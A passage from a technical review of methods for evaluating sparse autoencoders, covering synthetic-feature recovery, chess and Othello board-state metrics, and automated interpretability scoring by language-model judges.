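| Features | 16,384 | 3,200 | 1,000 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 | 768 |
| Features active at once | 34 | 20 | about 10 |
| Width of the SAEs | 4,096 | 3,200 | 16,000 |

ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none of Tang's features, with average cosines of only 0.21 and 0.24. Tang and colleagues compared the features with the encoder's weights instead of the decoder directions, which can understate recovery. In the "red triangle" example, the encoder row for "red" was (1, −0.75). Its cosine with the true direction is 0.8, so a latent that works perfectly would fail the test. But cosines this low probably reflect a real failure as well.

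TopK found nearly every feature in the first version of Korznikov's experiment, so the activations contained enough information to identify the directions. The other three designs failed to use that information, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench. At an L0 of 20, the average cosine between the true features and their closest latents was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. At an L0 of 100, TopK reached 0.83 and the others ranged from 0.38 to 0.50. Recovery was still poor for three of the four designs on this supposedly easier data, though explained variance ranged from 0.77 to 0.95.

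Matryoshka SAEs came last here but first in the benchmark's own paper. The two teams used different scores and mostly different values of L0, and training probably matters too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned the JumpReLU settings for synthetic data and gave Matryoshka SAEs an improved method for reviving dead latents, which raised their scores, especially at low L0. They left TopK out of their main comparison. A ranking on synthetic data therefore reflects training recipes as well as designs, as it does on a language model.

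Synthetic data can also help explain why SAEs fail, because the experimenter can change one property at a time. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, added constant offsets of different sizes to artificial activations. The larger the offset relative to the variation in the activations, the more latents were dead before training began. A latent whose encoder weights point away from a large offset always gets a negative input, so ReLU sets its output to zero. On real models, subtracting the average activation first removed this cause of dead latents.

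### What theory says about recovery

Theory can help distinguish features that no SAE could recover from those that training fails to find. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified SAE that has no offsets and whose encoder and decoder share weights. In their example, two features point in opposite directions and fire with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. They mostly cancel, leaving 0.2 along the first direction. The SAE assigns 0.2 to the first feature and 0 to the second. No other method could do better from this activation alone, because the first feature firing alone at 0.2 would produce the same activation.

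Cui and colleagues prove that their SAE recovers every feature's direction, and its correct strength on every input, if the features are so sparse that two almost never fire together. Real activations are unlikely to meet this condition, and the synthetic data sets with 20 and 34 active features don't come close. The condition is sufficient, but recovery may be possible without it. Finding the directions alone is a weaker result, and TopK found 99.9% of them in the first version of Korznikov's data, with 20 features active at once.

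Few general guarantees exist when there are more features than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that one known theorem on identifying linear features assumes equal numbers of latents and dimensions, which rules out superposition. It adds that a wider SAE supplies more candidate directions but doesn't show that the model uses them. However, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) presents a training method that provably recovers all the features of data from a particular statistical model. Recovery is therefore possible in principle despite superposition, but the guarantee covers only that method and that kind of data.

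Even when the true features are recoverable, an SAE may learn different ones. Tang and colleagues show that with more latents than features, many different SAEs can have zero reconstruction error, including some whose latents match no feature. For example, suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE has three latents with directions (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), with the same weights in the encoder. The first feature at strength 1 activates the first two latents at 0.71 each, and their contributions add up to (1, 0). The second feature likewise activates the first and third latents. The SAE also reconstructs every mixture of the two features exactly, up to rounding, yet no latent has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either feature.

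A sparsity penalty would favour the true features in this case, because each then needs one latent instead of two, but it favoured the wrong ones in the "animal" and "dog" example. So whether sparsity selects the true features depends on how they occur together.

Training can also stall at a bad solution when a better one exists. Tang and colleagues describe an SAE with two latents for two features at right angles. The first latent is active on both features and reconstructs either one as (0.5, 0.5), while the second is dead. The squared error is 0.5 for each feature, though a correct SAE would have none. Adjusting only the decoder or only the encoder doesn't reduce this error as long as the same latents stay active on the same features. Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum, and prove that a large class of solutions with mixed latents contains such points. They also show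 that a hierarchy of features makes the absorption pattern possible.

A real training run may not get stuck at these points, because it adjusts both halves of the SAE at once and its updates are partly random. Restarting dead latents may help it escape. Tang and colleagues found that restarting them lowered the final loss of an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B, but a lower loss does not show that the latents were closer to the model's features. Their mathematics also relies on an approximation that is accurate only when about one feature or fewer fires at a time.

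### Why failure tells more than success

All these data sets assume that every feature is a single direction and that activations are sums of features, which is the structure an SAE can represent. For this reason, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, since a design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real language model. A design that succeeds may still fail there, because some real features may not be single directions, and real activations may have other properties that nobody has thought to include. TopK, for example, did well on Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, but they found no comparable advantage for it on language-model activations and regard its synthetic success as an artefact of the simple setting.

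Failure on synthetic data counts against an SAE only if the data are no harder than a language model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting would be harder than theirs, since their features fire independently. Correlated features probably would be harder, but their features also overlap more than twice as much as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate for a billion features in Gemma-2-2B, which may make their data harder than real activations in that respect. Nobody knows how many features realistic data should have, how often they should fire or how much they should overlap, so a failure that persists across a range of settings is much stronger evidence than a low score on one.

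## Testing on chess and Othello models

Tests on synthetic data can't show whether a real network arranges its features as the experimenter did. Board-game models are more like ordinary language models, because nobody designs their features. They are small language models trained on lists of moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The training text includes no boards or rules, so a model must learn anything it represents about the position from predicting moves.

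A short program can label every position exactly, but it doesn't show which directions the model uses. Evaluators therefore have no equivalent of the MCC and have to compare the latents' activity with the labels.

### Evidence for an internal board

The method makes sense only if the model represents the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network with a 512-dimensional residual stream (about 25 million parameters) on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one enemy disc in a line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The model's first choice of move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second model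 that had never seen one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because the model represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. When they trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", the probes were right on 99.6% of squares, up from 75%.

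A probe can be accurate even if the model does not use the information the probe reads. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a proof that a linear readout can recover every pairwise combination of the inputs from some random networks, which have learned nothing. To test whether the model uses this information, Nanda and colleagues edited the activations, adding a probe's direction to the residual stream to change the owner of one disc. They then compared the moves the model ranked highest with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 2.7 errors per position without the edit and 0.1 with it, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed.

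The chess model comes from *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024). It has the same size and design as the Othello model, but it reads one character at a time and was trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. About 99.6% of its moves are legal. Linear probes identify the contents of 99.1% of squares, compared with 75% for a network with random weights, which scores that high partly because so many squares are empty. Karvonen also edited the model's internal board to delete a piece the model was about to move. This raised the share of its moves that were legal without that piece from 41% to 90%, but it also made the positions of some other pieces less distinct.

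### Turning the board into labels

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used the chess and Othello models to grade SAEs, before Karvonen led the work on SAEBench. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth layer, with widths of 4,096 and 8,192. Grading an SAE takes less than five minutes.

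Their labels are board state properties, yes-or-no facts about a position. In chess, 12 kinds of piece (six for each colour) and 64 squares give 768 properties, such as "a white knight is on f3". In Othello, two kinds of disc and 64 squares give 128. For chess, the team added a second list, of strategic properties: 12 single facts, such as whether there is a pin (a piece that can't move without exposing its king), and, for each square, whether the opponent threatens it and whether the player can legally move there.

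Some of these facts are easy to guess without seeing the board. Early in a game, most chess pieces are still where they started, so you can guess much of the position from the number of moves played. Karvonen and colleagues showed this with an SAE for the first layer, where the chess model has computed very little about the board. Its board reconstruction score, explained below, was 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted and 0.01 when they didn't. The team therefore excluded those pieces, along with empty squares.

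### Coverage and board reconstruction

Both of the study's measures treat a latent as a detector that is "on" when its activation exceeds a fraction t of the highest value it reaches in the data. If a latent peaks at 8 and t is 0.1, it is on whenever its activation is above 0.8. If t is 0, it is on whenever its activation is above zero. Karvonen and colleagues tried every t from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the best value was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

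Coverage measures whether the SAE has a single latent for each property. For every property, the evaluator finds the latent with the highest F1 score, then averages over the n properties:

coverage = (1/n) × sum over properties of (best F1 of any single latent)

Board reconstruction measures whether the latents together reveal the position. It has three steps:

1. On 1,000 games, find the latents that have a precision of at least 0.95 for each property. One latent may qualify for several properties.
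2. On 1,000 other games, predict that a property is true whenever at least one of its qualifying latents is on.
3. Calculate the F1 score of the predictions for each board, and average over all boards.

If a board has 20 pieces to find and the latents predict 18, of which 17 are right, that board's F1 is 2 × 17 / (18 + 20) = 0.89.

In the published formulas, each property or board can use its own best t, but the text describes choosing one t for the whole coverage score. The first version can raise scores but not lower them, so anyone who reuses the measures should state which version they used.

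Suppose that 100 test positions have a knight on f3, and that a latent is on in 40 positions, 38 of which have that knight. Its precision is 38/40 = 0.95, which just qualifies it for board reconstruction. Its recall is 38/100 = 0.38, so

F1 = 2 × 0.95 × 0.38 / (0.95 + 0.38) = 0.54

If no other latent has a higher F1, coverage for this property is 0.54. Suppose there is a second latent that is equally precise but is on in 40 different positions. Together the two identify 76 of the 100 knights with four false positives, so the pair has an F1 of 0.84. Coverage is still 0.54 because it scores each latent separately.

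The best chess scores follow the same pattern, with coverage of 0.48 and board reconstruction of 0.85. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap to latents that detect combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a latent has high precision for each fact, but it misses every position where only one of them is true. High reconstruction with low coverage therefore means that the SAE has kept the board information without giving each fact its own latent. The SAE described earlier, with one latent for every activation, is an extreme case. Each of its latents would identify one board perfectly but catch only a tiny share of the positions with any given property.

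Under the 0.95 rule, false alarms can accumulate across latents. If ten qualifying latents are all on in the same 38 correct positions, but each is also on in two incorrect positions that no other latent shares, their combined precision is only 38/58, or 0.66. A rare latent may also qualify by luck. *From States to Dynamics*, a more recent Othello study discussed below, requires a latent to be precise on at least ten positions, but a latent with a true precision of 0.9 has a 35% chance of being right ten times in a row. Such mistakes will show up in the separate test games and lower the score.

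### What the scores mean

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The linear probe is the natural upper reference point. It shows that nearly all the board information is in the activations in linear form, so the SAEs lost some of it and split much of the rest among features. As with synthetic data, the comparison favours the probe because it learned from labels. Small differences between SAEs deserve little weight. An appendix to the same study gives lower best scores for chess, 0.41 and 0.67, and doesn't explain why.

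The random-weight model is the lower reference point, and its coverage is well above zero. (Similar controls for language models come later.) Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that a property is true in a share p of positions, and that a latent is on in a share q of them for reasons that have nothing to do with the property. Its precision is p and its recall is q, so its F1 is 2pq/(p + q). This rises with q, so the best useless latent is one that is always on, with

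F1 = 2p/(1 + p)

A latent that is always on has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p) for a property that is true a fraction p of the time. This is 0.02 when p is 1%, 0.40 when p is 25%, and 0.67 when p is 50%. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 properties can be true at once, so the average p is at most about 4% and the latent scores 0.08 or less on average. In Othello, about half of the squares are empty on average over a game, so each colour holds about a quarter of the squares and the latent scores about 0.40. Board reconstruction avoids this problem because a latent that is always on qualifies only for properties that are true at least 95% of the time.

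The strategic properties in chess show how much the lower reference point matters:

| Property | Linear probe | Reconstruction | Coverage | Coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| A capture en passant is legal | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
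| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

It is better to report each property's gain in coverage over an SAE on the random-weight model than to report coverage alone. Coverage for having a queen is 0.96, but the random model gets 0.93, presumably because players usually do have a queen. The coverage of 0.54 for being able to give check is almost no evidence, because the random model gets 0.52, and so would a latent that was always on if check were available in 35% of positions. The coverage of 0.38 for forks is lower but much better evidence, since the random model gets only 0.07.

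A large gain over random weights can occur even if the trained model doesn't represent the board. For example, chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, so the model can detect a check by retaining only whether the opponent's last move ended with that sign.

The Othello coverage scores may also need correcting. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, reused the evaluation code and found that it ignores the 64 properties for empty squares but still divides the sum of F1 scores by 192, which is three states for each of the 64 squares. Coverage therefore can't exceed 128/192, or 0.67. Cao and colleagues left their own scores uncorrected to keep them comparable with those from 2024, which suggests that the older scores have the same ceiling. If so, the best SAE's score rises from 0.52 to 0.78 and the random model's from 0.27 to 0.41, which is close to what a latent that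 is always on would get. The linear probe's 0.99 is above the ceiling, so it can't have been calculated the same way, and the gap between SAEs and probes in Othello may be about half as large as it looks.

The 2024 table also doesn't include the model's own neurons as a baseline. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) applied both measures to the MLP neurons of chess models they had trained. An ordinary model with 4,096 neurons in the layer scored 0.36 on coverage and 0.61 on reconstruction. Their own design, which divides the layer into eight smaller networks and uses two of them for each token, scored 0.43 and 0.84. In another experiment, with a similar total number of parameters, a model with 8,192 neurons in the layer had a coverage of 0.53, while an SAE trained on a model with a quarter as many neurons had 0.45.

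Yang and colleagues trained their models separately and looked at a different part of the network, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. But they show that random weights are an easy baseline to beat. An SAE that scores 0.48 has clearly learned from the trained model, though individual neurons may already have detected many of the same facts fairly well.

### Differences that reconstruction quality hid

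SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents performed equally well on the usual graph of loss recovered against L0, but the wider ones had better coverage and board reconstruction at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues had expected the wider SAEs to be better because of their greater capacity, so they take this result as evidence that the new measures detect real improvements.

That is plausible, but wider SAEs also have an advantage on coverage because the metric uses the best latent for each property. Adding latents to an SAE can therefore raise the score but never lower it. Training SAEs of both widths on the random-weight model would show how much of the gain comes from having more candidates. This problem affects board reconstruction less, because extra latents can also add false positives.

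The second finding concerns p-annealing, the training method behind SAEBench's p-anneal SAEs, which the same study introduced. In place of the L1 penalty, it uses

z₁^p + z₂^p + …

and gradually lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 1 this equals the L1 penalty, and as p approaches 0 it approaches L0. For an activation of 3, the push towards zero is only 0.08 times as strong at p = 0.2 as at p = 1. For an activation of 0.05 it is 2.2 times as strong. The method therefore removes weak activations and leaves strong ones mostly alone. Training with a low p from the start tends to get stuck in poor solutions, which is why p begins at 1. The training code also keeps adjusting λ so that the overall strength of the penalty doesn't jump when p changes.

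Ordinary SAEs trained this way had consistently better coverage than those trained with a fixed L1 penalty, and about the same coverage as Gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation per input. Gated SAEs sometimes scored higher on loss recovered, so a researcher who used only the standard graph would have ranked the two differently. The measures still partly agreed with the graph, because the SAEs that scored best on both were at the bend in the curve, where reconstruction is already good and L0 is still low.

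### Properties that nobody listed

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on which properties the researchers thought of. For example, a latent that perfectly captured player skill would add nothing to either score, although the chess model evidently uses this feature. Karvonen's earlier paper showed that the model estimates how strong the players are, which helps it predict their moves. A linear probe could tell games by weak players from games by strong ones 89% of the time, compared with 70% on a random-weight model. Adding a "high skill" direction to the activations raised the model's win rate against a chess program from 16% to 31% in games that began with 20 random moves.

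Similarly, the 128 Othello properties describe only who owns each disc now, but Nanda and colleagues found that the model also linearly represents which discs the last move flipped, and that editing this information changes its next move. They also found that in the second half of the game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computes the full board, so it may rely partly on shortcuts.

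Later research moved from facts about the board to the rules that change it. Cao and colleagues review work that found individual neurons responding to a particular kind of capture and updating the colours of the discs. A latent for such a rule might be more important to the model than a latent for one square, but it would score badly on every property in the list.

One experiment tested whether SAEs help detect illegal moves. It measured the distance between the model's activations at consecutive moves, which tends to be unusually short when a move is illegal. Given one illegal and one legal move, this measure ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time. Using the activations of a Gated SAE's latents instead raised this to about 75%, the best result among eight SAE designs, some of which didn't help at all. A linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves reached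 94% in a separate test, so the SAE was useful mainly for detection without labels.

Omissions like these make low coverage hard to interpret. High coverage is still informative if it is well above the random model's, because the SAE could not have detected the listed properties without some information about the game.

### The model's own units

A list can also contain the right facts in the wrong form. Suppose a direction's activation is +1 when the player about to move owns the disc on e4 and −1 when the opponent does. A black disc on e4 then gives +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's turn. No linear probe can recover the colour from this direction, and a latent that is on for positive values will correctly predict "black disc on e4" only about half the time. An evaluator who scored the SAE on black and white discs over all moves would conclude that it had failed, even though it had found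 what the model represents.

Karvonen and colleagues saw this in a chess latent that seemed to detect a knight on either e2 or e7, which are mirror-image squares. The latent was active for e2 when black was to move and for e7 when white was to move. In the model's representation, both cases are the same, an opposing knight one step in front of the opponent's back row. The team avoided the problem by using only positions with white to move, so that "white" and "mine" always meant the same thing.

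*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same units as *Emergent Linear Representations*, even in an Othello model with a single layer. It attributes this to the rules for legal moves, which depend only on which discs are one's own. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, with very similar features.

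*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the model represents the board in more than one way. The researchers trained a probe that reached 99.4% accuracy, removed its directions from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to 33%, which they regard as chance and as proof that the representation is unique. But about half of the squares are empty, so always answering "empty" would do better than 33%, and the second probe may have trained badly. The test also could not detect a second representation that only a non-linear probe can read.

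Evaluators can avoid wrongly blaming the SAE by first training a linear probe for every property. In chess, the probe's F1 was below 0.95 for six of the 15 groups of properties, including pins and forks. If an SAE misses most pins, the reason may be that the model does not represent them linearly, or perhaps at all.

### From games to language

The evidence that these scores predict performance on language models is mixed. p-annealing matched Gated SAEs on coverage, but on SAEBench, which of the two did better depended on the measure. The mismatch is clearer for Matryoshka SAEs, which had a substantial advantage on several SAEBench measures. When Bussmann and colleagues tested them on the chess model, they scored about the same as ReLU, Gated, TopK and p-annealed SAEs on both coverage and board reconstruction at an L0 of up to 150, and slightly worse at higher values.

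Bussmann and colleagues suspect that the chess model's small size explains part of this. An L0 of 150 is 29% of its 512 dimensions but only about 7% of Gemma-2-2B's, so the same number of active latents is far less sparse in the chess model. They based their main conclusions on Gemma instead.

The choice of properties may be another reason. None of the 768 piece-and-square facts is a broader version of another, so the general latents of a Matryoshka SAE bring little advantage. The program that computes the labels could easily add broader properties, such as "one of my pieces is on f3" and "I have a knight on the king's side". Including them would show whether the advantage seen on language also appears on the chess model.

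The measures can still separate designs in some settings. Cao and colleagues compared eight SAEs of different designs on Othello, all with 8,192 latents and an L0 between 184 and 260. Their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Five of the SAEs came from the 2024 study and three were new, so training differences may account for some of that range.

Games also require a different kind of knowledge from language. A board has a fixed number of squares and its state follows exactly from the moves, whereas a text can be about anything and its concepts often have no sharp boundaries. Game models also differ depending on their training data. Cao and colleagues describe a study by Vafa and others in which an Othello model trained on random games treated the same board as the same state even when different moves had led to it, while a model trained on championship games did not. Like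 championship games, the text that language models learn from was produced by people with a purpose, so the orderly internal board of the random-game model may be a best case.

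## Scoring written explanations with a language model

Ordinary text has no equivalent of the rules of chess, so evaluators of SAEs trained on language models often test instead whether the latents are understandable. An SAE may have millions of latents, too many for people to check, so language models do most of the checking. Researchers call this automated interpretability.

### From example texts to a score

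Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the approach in 2023 to explain single neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, applied it to SAEs on a large scale. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. Run the model and the SAE over a large body of text, here 10 million tokens, and record where each latent is active.
2. For each latent, choose 40 short passages that activate it, mark the active tokens, and show the passages to a language model, the explainer. The explainer writes a short description of what they have in common.
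3. Give this explanation to another language model, the judge, along with new passages. Some of them activate the latent and some don't. The judge has to predict which is which.
4. Compare the predictions with the latent's real activations.

The judge's task has three main forms. Suppose the explanation is "banks and other financial institutions" and the test passage is "robbed the bank yesterday".

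- In **simulation**, the judge predicts how strongly the latent is active on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. If the real values are 0, 0, 8 and 0 and the judge predicts 0, 0, 6 and 2, the correlation is 0.94. Real tests pool the tokens of many passages.
- In **detection**, the judge says whether the latent is active anywhere in the passage.
- In **fuzzing**, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge says whether they fit the explanation. If the mark is on "yesterday", the right answer is no.

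Paulo and colleagues estimated the costs below for 100 passages per latent, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The human ratings come from a study described later in this section.

| | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge predicts | Strength on each token | Whether the passage activates the latent | Whether the marked tokens fit |
| Cost per 100,000 latents | $3,600 | $588 | $676 |
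| Correlation with human ratings | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Different scoring methods can disagree about the same explanation. Across 800 explanations, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores. One latent's explanation, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge could match a marked "is" to the explanation, but the explanation was too vague to show which passages would activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

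### Reading SAEBench's score

SAEBench uses a version of detection. It samples 1,000 latents that are not dead, collects their activations on 2 million tokens, and uses GPT-4o mini as the judge. The test set for each latent has 14 texts:

- 10 random texts;
- 2 texts on which the latent is most active;
- 2 other activating texts, drawn with a probability proportional to the latent's activation ("importance-weighted").

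The score is the share of the 14 that the judge classifies correctly. If none of the random texts happens to activate the latent, a judge who always answers "inactive" is right on 10 of 14, or 0.71, without using the explanation. A score of 0.84 is therefore less than halfway from this reference point to a perfect score:

(0.84 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.44 (before rounding)

Judges that make very different mistakes can also get the same score. A judge that gets all the inactive texts right can score 0.84 while recognising only 44% of the active ones. Another can score 0.84 by recognising every active text and wrongly accepting 22% of the inactive ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active texts and the accuracy on inactive texts. It is 0.72 for the first judge and 0.89 for the second, and always answering "inactive" scores 0.5.

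Even with a better formula, the measure may not help much in choosing between SAE designs. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated interpretability scores have often shown no statistically significant differences between them.

### Test texts that are too easy

Most latents are active on less than 0.1% of text, so a random text usually has nothing in common with the texts that activate them. Suppose a latent responds to "bank" only when it means the side of a river, and the explainer writes "the word 'bank'". The explanation is wrong about most uses of the word, but random texts seldom contain it, so the judge would still do very well.

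Paulo and colleagues suggest taking harder negative examples from texts that activate latents with similar decoder directions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) used a similar test with human annotators, who read an explanation and two texts with similar meanings and had to choose the one that activated the latent.

The way the software prepares the texts can also reveal the correct answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) studied fuzzing results for 500 latents of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents. Neuronpedia cuts most activating passages so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code, partly by inference.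 A rule that only counts the marks relies less on that reconstruction and scored 0.969.

This does not show that the judges used the shortcut, and they rarely followed the middle-token rule in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also compared simulation scores for 49 latents on passages with and without the position cue. Scores were higher with the cue, but the two rankings of the latents correlated at 0.73, and the test did not show that the cue changed the order. The test used only one judge, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

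SAEBench shows its test texts without marks, so neither rule works there, but its "always inactive" rule plays a similar role. Chen's advice to report the best score that a rule can get without the explanation applies to both. Shuffling the explanations between latents is another useful control. On passages cut at random positions, one commercial judge had a simulation score of 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the explanations.

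### A bad score may be the explainer's fault

A low score can mean that the latent makes no sense, or that the explainer described it badly. The choice of example texts alone can greatly change the score. Paulo and colleagues tested a latent that responds to "buffer", "buff" and similar words. When they gave the explainer only the examples with the strongest activations, it described the concept of a buffer, and this explanation scored 0.74 on detection. With examples from the whole range of activations, it also mentioned the other words and scored 0.93. For a latent about food and leftovers, the strongest examples gave a score of 0.89, while the wider range led to a worse explanation that scored 0.54.

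*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examined such choices systematically and concluded that they account for most of the variation in scores. Chen reports that the text corpus and which examples were drawn mattered more than the SAE design. Better explainers can also raise scores without any change to the SAE. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had a system propose several explanations and test them on new prompts, which improved on explanations written in one attempt. A fair comparison between SAEs therefore needs the same explainer, judge, prompts and texts.

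Explanations can also be written in a structured language for describing patterns, instead of free text. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that their structured explanations were as accurate as free-text ones, but shorter and more consistent.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid the problem by leaving out the explanation. Their judge gets five passages, four that activate a latent and one "intruder" that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The test also gives credit to a latent whose pattern is easy to recognise but hard to put into words.

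### Agreement with people

The human ratings in the table use a four-point scale for how well explanations matched passages, and cover 81 explanations and 700 passages. Fuzzing correlated best with the ratings, at 0.69, while two scores that need less compute reached only about 0.3. These correlations support using fuzzing or detection to sort good explanations from bad ones, but the scores could still be wrong for many individual latents.

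Language models and people agreed more closely on intruder detection. On 56 latents from SAEs for a small language model, the rank correlation between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy and people's was 0.85. People found the intruder 65% of the time on average. They usually did better than Claude, so there was no sign that it relied on patterns too obscure for people to see. The agreement may be higher partly because people and Claude did the same task, whereas Paulo and colleagues' raters did a different task from the model. The people were also the two researchers who wrote the study, and they know SAEs better than most users would.

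*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adapted the explanation score to SAEs for vision models, and a user study supported the adapted score as a measure of how good people find the explanations. But the usual metrics for SAE interpretability did not correlate with this score or with one another.

### What a good explanation can miss

**Weak activations.** An explanation can score well on SAEBench even if it fits only a latent's strongest activations. Suppose a latent is active on 100 texts, with strength 10 on ten of them and strength 1 on the other 90. SAEBench's four active test texts are the two top texts and two importance-weighted draws, each with a 53% chance (100/190) of picking one of the ten strong texts. On average, about three of the four would come from the strongest tenth. In Paulo and Belrose's study, intruders were harder to find among weak activations, though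 accuracy stayed well above chance.

**Causal role.** An explanation can describe the texts that activate a latent without describing how the latent affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. They proposed intervention scoring for such cases. The experimenter changes the latent while the model writes, then measures how much more probable a judge finds the explanation "reputation" after reading this text than after reading the model's normal text. Large changes can make the effect too easy to recognise, so comparisons should use changes that shift the model's predictions by the same amount. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, which suggests that some latents are understandable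 mainly through their effects.

Trivial latents can get high explanation scores. A latent that is active on every "the" is easy to explain and should score almost perfectly, but the explanation reveals little about the model's computation because the word is already in the input. An evaluator can check for this by measuring how well the current token alone predicts the latent's activation. SAEs trained on models with random weights can also score highly, a problem discussed later.

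### Sensitivity

An explanation score is a poor measure of a latent's recall. For example, the "animal" latent described earlier fails to activate on dogs because of absorption. If 1% of random texts mention a dog, SAEBench's ten random texts would include a mention only about 10% of the time. Even if the judge wrongly expected the latent to activate on every dog, the score would fall by an average of only 10 × 0.01 / 14 = 0.007.

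Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this weakness directly. They define sensitivity as the probability that a latent is active on texts similar to those that activate it, and their test needs no written explanation:

1. Collect 15 activating snippets for a latent: the 10 strongest and 5 importance-weighted ones.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1 mini and ask for 10 new texts of the same kind.
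3. Run the new texts through the model and the SAE. The sensitivity is the share that activates the latent.

For an SAE with one million latents on Gemma 2 2B, sensitivity correlated at only 0.24 with SAEBench's explanation score. Of 1,347 latents with an explanation score of at least 0.9, which allows at most one mistake in 14 texts, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Ten texts per latent is a small sample, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 has a 3% probability of scoring 0.5 or less, but its probability of scoring 0.2 or less is below one in 10,000, so chance can't explain the 23.

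To check whether the generated texts were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues asked annotators to compare new texts with a latent's activating examples, without telling them where the new texts came from. The annotators judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. The low scores therefore seem to result mostly from the latents.

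Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity. In the Gemma Scope collection, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with one million. Sensitivity also fell with width for all seven designs in SAEBench, including Matryoshka SAEs, while explanation scores generally rose. An evaluator who looked only at explanation scores would therefore see an improvement even though the latents had become less reliable detectors.

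Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents from these averages, along with latents that often became inactive when their texts were shortened. This removed 51% of the latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at one million, so the comparison between widths is less certain than the narrow ranges suggest. The test may also miss some absorption. For example, if the "animal" latent's examples contain only cats and horses, the generator may not write about dogs.

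### CE-Bench

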